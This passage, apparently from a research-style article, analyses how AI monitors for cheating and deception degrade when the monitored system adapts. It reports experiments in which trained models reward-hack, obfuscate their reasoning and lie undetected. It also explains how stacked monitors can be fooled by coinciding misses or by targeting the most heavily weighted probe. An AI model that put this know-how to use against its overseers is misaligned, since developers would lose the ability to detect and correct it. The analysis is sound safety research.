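The total shift is only 0.51 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, undetected cheats would make up 96% of all answers.

#### Worst cases, not forecasts

This invented reward does as much damage as the bound allows for its divergence because it distinguishes only between undetected cheats and everything else. Real training changes many things at once, including style, length and accuracy, so most of the divergence may be unrelated to the monitor. The undetected rate can also fall if honest solutions earn as much as undetected cheats, so the bounds give the maximum damage but don't predict that any will occur.

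A similar limit applies to the monitor's scores. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that neither training nor best-of-$n$ selection can raise the average reward by more than an amount proportional to $\sqrt D$, provided extreme rewards are rare enough under the old system. If a monitor's score lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 0.1 when $D = 0.02$ nats.

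A developer can also use the bound to decide how much safety margin to leave. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) builds prediction sets that keep nearly the right coverage for every new distribution within a chosen divergence of the old one. To promise an undetected rate of at most 1% after a shift of 0.01 nats, the developer needs an original rate of about 0.16%. After a shift of 1 nat, the same promise would need an original rate of about $10^{-46}$, which is too low for any test set to establish.

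Bengio and colleagues use a bound of the same form in a safety argument for a proposed AI system that makes predictions but pursues no goals. They group possible predictors by their training loss and show that the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}},$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. To keep $C_{\text{bad}}$ small, they forbid any training signal based on what the deployed predictions cause, and they don't let developers choose between saved versions by errors measured after deployment. Their case that $C_{\text{bad}}$ will then be small is an argument about how training works, and they have not measured it.

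When a system reasons about the monitor without feedback, the bound $Q(E)\le B\,P(E)$ still holds, but the developer has no sample count or training penalty from which to calculate $B$. The developer would instead have to compare the system's answers in calibration and in use.

### When base monitors miss the same answers

Stacking adds a weakness of its own, because its benefit depends on base monitors making different mistakes. Suppose the probe and the prompted model each miss 10% of cheats, their misses are independent, and the stacked monitor flags an answer if either does. It then misses 1% of cheats. If the assistant adapts so that the misses coincide, the stacked monitor misses 10%:

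| Share of cheats | Both catch | Only the probe catches | Only the prompted model catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Coinciding misses | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Neither base monitor's own miss rate has risen, so a developer who tracks only those rates would not notice the change. The reward encourages this change because the system gets no reward for a cheat that either monitor flags. In practice, the individual miss rates would probably rise too.

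The necessary shift is small. Among cheating answers it is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.81} \approx 0.33 \text{ nats},$$

and if only 10% of answers cheat, it is about 0.03 nats over all answers. Each further monitor with a 10% miss rate adds another 0.33 nats. With five independent monitors, the joint miss rate is 0.001%, and a shift of 1.3 nats among the cheats is enough to bring it back to 10%. Adding monitors therefore reduces the joint miss rate exponentially, while the shift that undoes the reduction grows only linearly.

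#### The starting point is not independence

Different monitors' misses overlap even before the monitored system adapts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of two judges. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models tested, including models from different companies. The two monitors above would both miss 2.9% of cheats, instead of 1%, if their misses had a correlation of 0.21.

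*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to make errors differ.

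Mixing types of monitor may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and models built for making decisions had correlated errors. It tested only two decision models, and its data couldn't separate several possible causes, such as shared training data and unstated conventions in the scoring rules. A monitored language model might learn to exploit any weakness the monitors share.

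#### The combiner's weights become wrong

A trained combiner also relies on the old pattern of errors. Suppose both base monitors also flag 10% of honest answers, independently, and half of all answers are cheats. When neither monitor flags an answer, a combiner trained on the old data estimates the probability of a cheat as

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9} \approx 1.2\%.$$

Once the misses coincide, the correct figure is $0.10/(0.10+0.81)$, or 11%. When exactly one monitor flags an answer, the combiner still estimates a 50% chance of dishonesty, although every such answer is now honest. The combiner is therefore overconfident about the answers that matter most and raises needless suspicion about the others.

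Training against the combined score also puts the most pressure on the base model with the largest weight. The logistic combiner in the first section gave the prompted model a weight of 2, the fine-tuned classifier 1 and the probe 4. For an answer with base scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.80, its final score was 0.83. Lowering the probe's score by 0.2 brings the final score to 0.69, just below the threshold of 0.7. The prompted model's score would have to fall by 0.4 for the same effect, and reducing the classifier's score to zero would still leave the final score at 0.79. If the assistant learns to lower the probe's score while still cheating, the combiner keeps giving the probe the most weight even though it is now the least reliable input.

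### Strategic classification

The theory of strategic classification assumes from the start that whoever is being classified will respond. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$) each input. Contestant then changes an input $x$ into whatever gives the best result after costs:

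$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big],$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $y$. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, and maximises

$$P\big(h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big),$$

where $h$ is the true label. The best value Jury can reach is called the strategic maximum.

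Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that predicts a child's success from the number of books in the family's home, which families can increase by buying books. Suppose a monitor uses a feature $x$, between 0 and 10, that measures how thorough an answer looks, and that answers are acceptable from 5 upwards. Suppose also that raising $x$ by one point takes the assistant one unit of effort, and that a pass is worth two units. If the monitor passes answers from 5 upwards, the assistant inflates every answer that starts between 3 and 5, and the monitor passes these bad answers. If the threshold is 7, the assistant inflates only answers that start above 5, so the monitor's verdicts are correct except for answers at exactly 5, which are acceptable but fail.

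The stricter threshold works only if the assistant inflates acceptable answers too. If it doesn't make an honest answer at 6 look more thorough than it is, the monitor raises a false alarm.

For "separable" costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the strategic maximum. Such costs have the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\ c_2(y) - c_1(x)\},$$

so the cost of a change comes from one number for the starting point and one for the destination. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the algorithm classified more accurately than a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming, and it tolerated substantial errors in the assumed costs. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

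*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two inputs, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. For an assistant that can either edit tests or hard-code outputs, switching from one to the other would have to be free in at least one direction, and there is no reason to expect that.

Applying the theory to a monitor raises two further problems. First, the developer doesn't know how much the assistant loses by changing its output. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner with the same problem, who must infer from repeated interaction how people respond. It compares the learner's average loss with that of the best fixed classifier, taking into account that people would have responded differently to that classifier. Second, Hardt and colleagues assume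 that changing an input never changes its true label. But an assistant can avoid a flag by writing honest code, which changes the label and is what the developer wants.

Hardt and colleagues do not consider keeping the classifier secret a robust defence, since details can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models the case where the classifier $f$ is hidden, so Contestant estimates it from available data and responds to the estimate $\hat f$ instead. This is the closest formal match to an assistant that reasons about a monitor without feedback. How well the assistant evades the monitor then depends on how closely $\hat f$ resembles $f$ on the answers it wants to give.

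### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Developers often respond to a changing system by collecting new labelled outputs and retraining the monitor. The system then adapts to the new monitor, and the cycle repeats. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process converges, and shows that strategic classification is a special case of its framework.

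Let $\theta$ be the monitor's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of labelled answers once the assistant has responded to that monitor. The performative risk is the monitor's expected loss on the answers that it brings about itself:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A monitor is optimal if it minimises this risk. It is stable if retraining on the answers it brings about returns the same monitor:

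$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

#### Stable and optimal monitors can differ

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The forecaster predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the coin then lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The stable choice of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable $\theta$ is 0.25 and the optimal $\theta$ is about 0.33.

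When $X=1$, the stable forecaster predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster predicts 83%, which raises the true chance to 77%. That forecast is slightly too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, so the expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecaster.

A developer who finds that retraining no longer changes the monitor can't conclude that it works well. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to a stable point with the highest possible performative risk, which is the expected loss on the data that results from deploying the model. In the monitor's case, the assistant may have settled on cheats that look the same as honest work in the monitor's inputs.

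#### The convergence condition

The theorem uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity**, $\varepsilon$: how far the distribution of answers moves when the monitor's parameters move by one unit. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness**, $\beta$ (not the penalty from the training objective): the most that the gradient of the loss can change when the parameters or the data move by one unit.
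- **Strong convexity**, $\gamma$: the least amount by which the loss curves upward in every direction.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable monitor by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1,$$

retraining converges to a single stable monitor. With a ratio of 0.8, the distance shrinks a hundredfold in at most 21 rounds, and with 0.5 it takes at most seven. If the loss also changes by at most $L$ when the data move by one unit, every stable monitor lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, so the two nearly coincide when sensitivity is low.

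Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise states that the guarantee no longer holds in that case. Retraining may still converge without it.

#### Does an AI system meet it?

A fine-tuned classifier does not meet the guarantee's conditions, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. A logistic combiner on a few base scores is more likely to meet them, because its loss is convex and a penalty on squared weights makes it strongly convex. Suppose $\beta$ is 4 and the penalty gives $\gamma=0.01$. Sensitivity must then be below $\gamma/\beta=0.0025$. If raising the probe's weight by 1 caused the probe score to fall by 0.2 on just 2% of answers, the average score would fall by 0.004, which exceeds the limit. A heavier penalty would allow more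 sensitivity but would also pull the weights towards zero.

Thresholds are a more basic obstacle because they can leave retraining with no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecaster who chooses $\theta$ between 0 and 1 to predict an outcome that is 0 when $\theta\ge\tfrac12$ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, which is how most monitors are used.

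Suppose the assistant can cheat by editing tests or by hard-coding outputs, and each retrained monitor learns only from the latest answers. When the monitor catches edited tests, the assistant hard-codes outputs. The next monitor catches hard-coded outputs but misses edited tests, so the assistant switches back. Keeping old examples in the training data would break this particular cycle, but the developer would no longer be following the procedure in the theorem.

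The framework also assumes that the same monitor always leads to the same distribution of answers. A trained assistant violates this assumption because earlier monitors have affected its weights. An assistant that once learned to avoid the probe may still do so after the developer removes the probe.

Even if all the conditions held, the finite-data version of the theorem requires sensitivity to be below $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and a number of examples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Collecting enough examples might be feasible for three base scores, but not for thousands of activations. The convergence result is therefore useful mainly for identifying what makes retraining unstable, and it gives little assurance about an actual AI system. A developer could estimate sensitivity by training copies of the assistant against two slightly different monitors and comparing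 their answers, but a small difference in that test would not rule out a large one for another pair of similar monitors.

### How a reused test set wears out

When developers adjust the assistant or the monitor after each test, they often reuse the same test set. The error estimates from that set then become too low, even for answers from the original distribution.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare questions fixed in advance with adaptive questions, which depend on earlier results. The number of fixed questions for which a test set can give accurate averages grows exponentially with the size of the set. If the questions are adaptive and the analyst receives exact averages, the number grows only linearly, and a single round of adaptation can produce a false result. They cite Kaggle competitions, where participants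 repeatedly submit models and receive scores on one test set. Final scores on a second, unused test set often show that the models had overfitted to the first.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pure noise in a follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the reused test set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

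The damage depends on how much the developer learns about the test set. If everything learned so far fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ different histories, each of which could have led to a different monitor. The probability that the final estimate is badly wrong is therefore at most $2^k$ times what it would be for a single, fixed monitor. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% margin of

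$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20 + k\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test answers, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a fixed monitor. It grows to 2.2 points after ten pass-or-fail results and 6.0 points after a hundred. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, but an exact error count can take 10,001 values and so carry up to about 13 bits. Eight such counts can exceed 100 bits. Limiting feedback can therefore keep the margin smaller.

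A fixed set of test tasks can become unreliable in the same way. If developers revise the assistant until its answers to the same 1,000 tasks raise few flags, the low flag rate may reflect changes that work only on those tasks. Testing on new tasks would correct for that, but measuring the miss rate would still require new labels.

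## What happens in experiments when the system adapts?

In experiments, training a system against a monitor often makes that monitor less accurate, and sometimes also reduces the accuracy of monitors not used in the training. How much accuracy falls depends on how accurate the monitor was at the start, how far training lets the system move from its starting point, and what feedback the system receives.

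### Lower scores and lost separation

A monitor's scores for cheating answers can fall below the old threshold while remaining higher than its scores for honest answers. A new threshold then solves the problem. But if the two sets of scores move together, no threshold works well. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") shows how far apart they are, in standard deviations:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{\text{cheat}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{honest}}^2\right)}},$$

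where each $\mu$ is an average score and each $\sigma$ a standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 then corresponds to chance.

The table uses invented figures for a monitor with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Average, honest | Average, cheating | Standard deviation | $d'$ | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
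|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Scores fall | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 4.0 | 75% | 0% |
| Scores no longer separate | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 2.3% | 91% |

In the second row, moving the threshold to 0.30 brings both error rates back to 2.3%. In the third, even a threshold of 0.75 leaves both at 37%. A developer who tracked only the miss rate would not notice the third problem.

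### Do monitors kept in reserve stay accurate?

A reserve monitor is one whose scores the developer keeps out of the monitored system's training so it can serve as an independent check. In July 2026, researchers tested this idea by training Qwen3-8B on short programming tasks with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was 1 for passing a public test, minus $\lambda$ times one monitor's suspicion score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Many runs used $\lambda=1$. The model could pass the test by hard-coding the expected output, while models that stayed honest reached a task score of only about 60%.

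The experiment used six monitors. Four were prompted language models. Claude Haiku 3 and DeepSeek-chat were each used in two versions, one that read only the trained model's output and one that also read its written reasoning. Haiku was the weaker monitor, with an AUROC of about 0.90 on example solutions, compared with about 0.99 for DeepSeek-chat. The other two monitors were linear probes, one for deception and one for reward hacking on these tasks. The probes read the trained model's text through an unchanged copy of the original model, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in the text.

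The clearest failure came in a run where the system was trained against the weaker judge with access to the reasoning. The stronger judge with the same access was not used in training, but its $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If scores were normally distributed with equal variances, it would have caught about 92% of cheats at a 1% false-positive rate before training and 14% afterwards. The weaker judges and both probes fell to chance.

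The monitors failed in different ways. The weaker judges' scores for cheating answers dropped to near zero. The stronger judges still gave cheating answers high scores, but they had also begun to give honest answers higher scores. The probes ended up giving high scores to everything.

Training against the stronger judge seemed, on average, to improve most other monitors' ability to separate cheating from honest answers. Training against the weaker judge made the probes worse at this, and training against a probe made all the language-model judges worse. These averages cover runs in which the cheating rate exceeded 10% at some point. Most monitors also got slightly worse when no monitor was in the reward, so the researchers subtracted this loss to isolate the effect of the penalty.

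Drops in score carried over from one monitor to another more consistently than losses of separation did. When training lowered the stronger judge's scores for cheats, the weaker judge's scores tended to fall by at least as much. But the stronger judge's scores often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a system fooled that judge completely.

The researchers trained only one starting model, a few dozen times, in one environment, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. They also couldn't explain why some monitors lost more separation when held in reserve than when used in the reward. The experiment shows that a reserve monitor can fail, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

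Earlier work had found a narrower version of the effect. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* trained Qwen3-4B in toy environments against a monitor that read only final outputs. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, became less useful for detecting bad behaviour even though no monitor had penalised that reasoning. The paper called this "feedback spillover". *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* also reports the effect, and describes changes to training that reduced it in two of three settings.

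### Does accuracy before training predict accuracy afterwards?

A monitor's accuracy on old answers poorly predicts how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. They ran each setup with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. When they penalised answers flagged by a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

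They then simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, but random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with the 90% monitor, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

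In another test, Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on outputs from three earlier runs, then used it as a penalty while repeating those runs with the same seeds. None of the repeated runs ended in reward hacking, and the probe scored the trained model's activations the same as the original model's. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed most cheating, but its scores were 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. The new seeds were similar to held-out data, and testing only on the original seeds would have made the probe look more robust than it was.

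More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped one judge and hurt another.

### A lie detector that only affects the labels

A monitor can influence training even when its score never appears in the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies this using a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). The developer trains a probe on a small set of responses with reliable labels, then runs it on the rest. A trusted but expensive reviewer checks the responses the probe flags, and a cheaper reviewer, who tends to prefer convincing lies, checks the others.

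The experiments used DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The probability that the reviewer prefers the truth is then

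$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}+e^{R_{\text{lie}}}},$$

so an undetected lie wins about 73% of the time and a detected one about 12%.

#### Detection rate and training method

The detector's true-positive rate, $t$, is one minus its miss rate. If the system doesn't adapt, a lie earns $2-3t$ on average, so telling the truth earns more once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Frequent lying above that point suggests that the system has adapted to the detector.

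Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question, a reward model trained on the reviewers' preferences scores them, and training favours those with higher scores. DPO trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of responses, without scoring the model's own responses. The table shows three of the resulting systems, all trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave deceptive responses 22% of the time before this training.

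| Training method | True-positive rate | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% when the true-positive rate fell below about 75%, although other passages in the paper give a threshold nearer 60% or 70%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates. The detector caught more than 99% of lies only when its false-positive rate was over 10%.

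Even for the system that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored well above truthful responses, although nearly all its responses scored below the training threshold. A lower threshold could have caught many of these lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

#### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

GRPO includes the KL penalty from the last section, with weight $\beta$. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, values of $\beta$ below 0.05 produced about 90% undetected lies, while stronger penalties brought deception close to zero. When it caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. DPO kept deception below 10% at that detection rate, even with very weak penalties.

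Cundy and Gleave question whether such a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers increasingly use weak penalties when training models to reason. They also found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same true-positive rate.

#### Larger models and mismatched data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GRPO-style experiments with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a related algorithm that also learns from the model's own outputs. The researchers adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence at 0.15, so that larger models couldn't differ simply because training had changed them more. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the fine-tuning data, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the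 smallest model to 14% for the largest.

Even 14% is far higher than we would expect from the original miss rate. If the detector still missed only 1% of lies at the same threshold, at most 1% of responses would be undetected lies. Retraining the probe on the trained models' activations barely changed the results.

The detector also had to learn from the right data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two other datasets and set their thresholds to catch 90% of the DolusChat lies. The results for honest responses were:

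| Model | Wrongly flagged, detector trained on DolusChat | Wrongly flagged, detectors trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

The systems trained with these detectors had similar rates of undetected deception, but reviewing so many false alarms would remove most of the savings. False alarms were also a problem when the model was fine-tuned on its own responses but the detector had learned from text written by other models. For an 8-billion-parameter model, such a detector flagged more than half of all truthful responses at high true-positive rates. Adding the model's own responses to the detector's training data reduced the problem.

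Both lie-detector studies measured deception only on DolusChat, where the conversation shows whether a response is true. A monitor that reads the text can easily spot these lies, so the results may not carry over to lies that only a probe could detect.

### When bad behaviour starts after testing

In those experiments, the system adapts because a monitor affects its training. A different problem arises when an adversary waits until testing is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an evaluator who observes a system for a while, certifies it, and then stops checking. The adversary can interfere with the system at any time, for example by changing the text that an AI agent reads, and can tell when the evaluator has certified it.

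Suppose the adversary does nothing during the test. The evaluator's observations then follow the same distribution as they would with no adversary, so no statistical test can distinguish the two cases. If the evaluator certifies a harmless system with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the adversary's target gets certified just as often. Let $p$ be the chance of a violation on each later task without interference and $v$ the chance with it. Over $H$ unchecked tasks, the expected number of extra violations is at least

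$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma).$$

With 1,000 tasks, $v=0.5$, $p=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.05$, that is 456 extra violations. A larger or stricter test doesn't lower this figure if it certifies harmless systems just as often. The result holds only if nobody can withdraw the certificate and the adversary keeps its access.

Singh tested the effect on AI agents handling simulated banking tasks. Each of 48 test histories led to certification, and the agent then continued from the same point with and without interference. It committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of 191 tasks without it. One further task without interference timed out.

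### A monitor whose rule the adversary knows

Singh also tested monitors that keep checking after certification and permanently stop the agent if there are too many violations. The main one compares the number of violations so far with a reference rate $p_0$. After $t$ tasks and $K_t$ violations, it computes

$$M_t = \frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t},$$

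where the $r_j$ are $H$ evenly spaced rates between $p_0$ and 1. Each term says how much better a higher violation rate explains the record than $p_0$ does. Singh calls this a mixture monitor because it averages over possible violation rates. It does not combine several classifiers.

The test used $H=24$ tasks and $p_0=0.05$, and stopped the agent when $M_t$ reached 20. If the true violation rate never exceeds 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. A violation on the first task raises $M_t$ to 10.5, and a second on the next task raises it to about 138, which stops the agent.

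A language model acted as the adversary and decided before each task whether to interfere. It received the monitor's exact rule, the current value of $M_t$ and the verified outcome of every earlier task. Singh ran 48 matched sets of tasks under each condition. One condition used a simpler monitor that tests only for a violation rate of 50%.

| | No monitor | Mixture monitor | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
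| Average violations per run | 12.00 | 3.81 | 4.71 |
| Computed worst-case average | 12.00 | 5.62 | 5.92 |
| Runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Average tasks carried out | 24.00 | 12.21 | 16.69 |

The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, partly by ending runs early. Shorter runs don't explain the whole drop, because 12.21 tasks at the original rate of one violation every two tasks would still have produced about 6.1 violations. The adversary also interfered on fewer tasks, 68% instead of 99%. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without interference.

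The worst case, 5.62, is the highest average any adversary could achieve if interference succeeds half the time and violations never happen otherwise. The language model averaged 3.81, about two thirds of that, so a better adversary could cause more harm. Singh has not released the code or the records of individual runs, which limits independent checks.

### A bounded count is not a low miss rate

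A low miss rate limits the share of bad outputs that escape detection, but not their number. A monitor that misses 1% of cheating answers will miss about 100 out of 10,000, and more if the cheating continues. The mixture monitor limits how many violations occur before the agent stops, but it counts each violation only after it has happened, so it prevented none of the average 3.81 violations per run. Such a limit may be acceptable for small, reversible errors, but not if a single violation could be disastrous.

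For at least eight tasks, Singh proves a limit that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. By the time the agent stops or finishes, the number of violations above the reference rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac H2\left(\ln\frac H\alpha + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on the false-alarm probability. For the 24-task test, this allows over 13 violations in total, more than the average without any monitor. The proven limit therefore says little about such a short run, and the 5.62 comes from a separate calculation. For 10,000 tasks with the same settings, the total is at most about 792, whereas an adversary that succeeded on half of the tasks would otherwise cause about 5,000.

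The proof doesn't assume exchangeability, so the limit still holds when the adversary changes its behaviour. The proof requires a correct record of violations and a permanent stop when the alarm sounds. If the record came from a stacked monitor's flags, the limit would cover only flagged violations, and undetected ones could keep accumulating.

### What adapted, and what survived?

| Experiments | What adapted | Feedback | What survived |
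|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve monitors | Qwen3-8B's weights | One monitor's score for each answer | The stronger judge kept most of its accuracy in many runs, but not all |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B's weights | A penalty for flagged answers | Simulated monitors with random errors remained useful |
| Cundy and Gleave; Hollinsworth and colleagues | The weights of Llama and Qwen models | Preferences influenced by a lie detector | Mostly honest behaviour, given accurate detection, a strong penalty or fixed training pairs |
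| Singh | An outside adversary's decisions, with no change to any weights | The monitor's rule, its current value and past outcomes | A limit on violations, at the cost of about half the tasks |

None of these experiments tests a stacked monitor. The reserve-monitor experiment comes closest because it recorded six scores for the same system, but it did not train a combiner on them. Its results suggest that a combiner could lose several useful inputs at once, as in the run where the weaker judges and both probes fell to chance level. The stronger judges' scores were still somewhat informative in that run, but a combiner would have needed new weights to use them well.

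## Which remedies restore part of the guarantee?

New labels can restore the error limits after the coding assistant adapts, but only for the version of the assistant that produced the labelled answers. Other remedies slow the loss of accuracy or detect it, and one addresses the separate problem of hidden goals in the monitor.

### Retraining on the adapted system's answers

Suppose the assistant has adapted to its stacked monitor, and the developer wants a new monitor for the assistant as it is now. One round of retraining has these steps:

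1. Freeze the assistant, because any further update would change the answers that the monitor has to score.
2. Collect new answers and label them, including a random sample of those that the old monitor passed.
3. Set aside a new calibration set, drawn at random from all the new answers.
4. Repeat the K-fold procedure on the remaining new answers, together with any old answers worth keeping, to get new out-of-fold scores, a new combiner and retrained base models. Old and new answers to the same programming task go in the same fold.
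5. Set the threshold using the acceptable answers in the calibration set, and estimate the miss rate from separate bad ones.

The new combiner can't learn from the old out-of-fold scores. They came from the old fold models, and retrained base models will score the same answers differently. The old scores also reflect how reliable each base model was on the old assistant's answers. Suppose the probe was correct on 80% of those answers but, even after retraining, is correct on only 55% of the new assistant's answers. Its log-odds weight should fall from 1.39 to 0.20. If the developer pools 1,000 old scores with 1,000 new ones, the weight will be 0.73, and the combiner will still rely too much on the probe.

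The old answers can stay in the base models' training data, where they help the monitor recognise cheats that may return. If there are enough new answers, the combiner should train only on those.

#### Why some passed answers need labels

Reviewers usually look at the answers a monitor flags. Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a week, of which 5,000 cheat. The old monitor catches 4,000 of the cheats and also flags 950 honest answers. If reviewers label only these 4,950 answers, the new training data contain none of the 1,000 missed cheats, which the new monitor most needs to learn from. The old monitor's miss rate, measured on these labels, is zero.

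A random audit fixes this. If reviewers also label 2,000 of the 95,050 passed answers, they should find about 21 cheats. Each audited answer represents about 47.5 passed ones, so the estimate is about 1,000 missed cheats and a miss rate of 20%. With only 21 cheats, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 13% to 28%. Each audited answer should also have a weight of 47.5 when training the base models and the combiner, or cheating will be far too common in the training data.

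The developer can audit a larger share of the answers just below the threshold, where missed cheats are often more common, as long as every passed answer has a known chance of being audited. The developer must still audit some of the lowest-scoring answers, because an adapted assistant may cheat in ways that the monitor scores as clearly honest.

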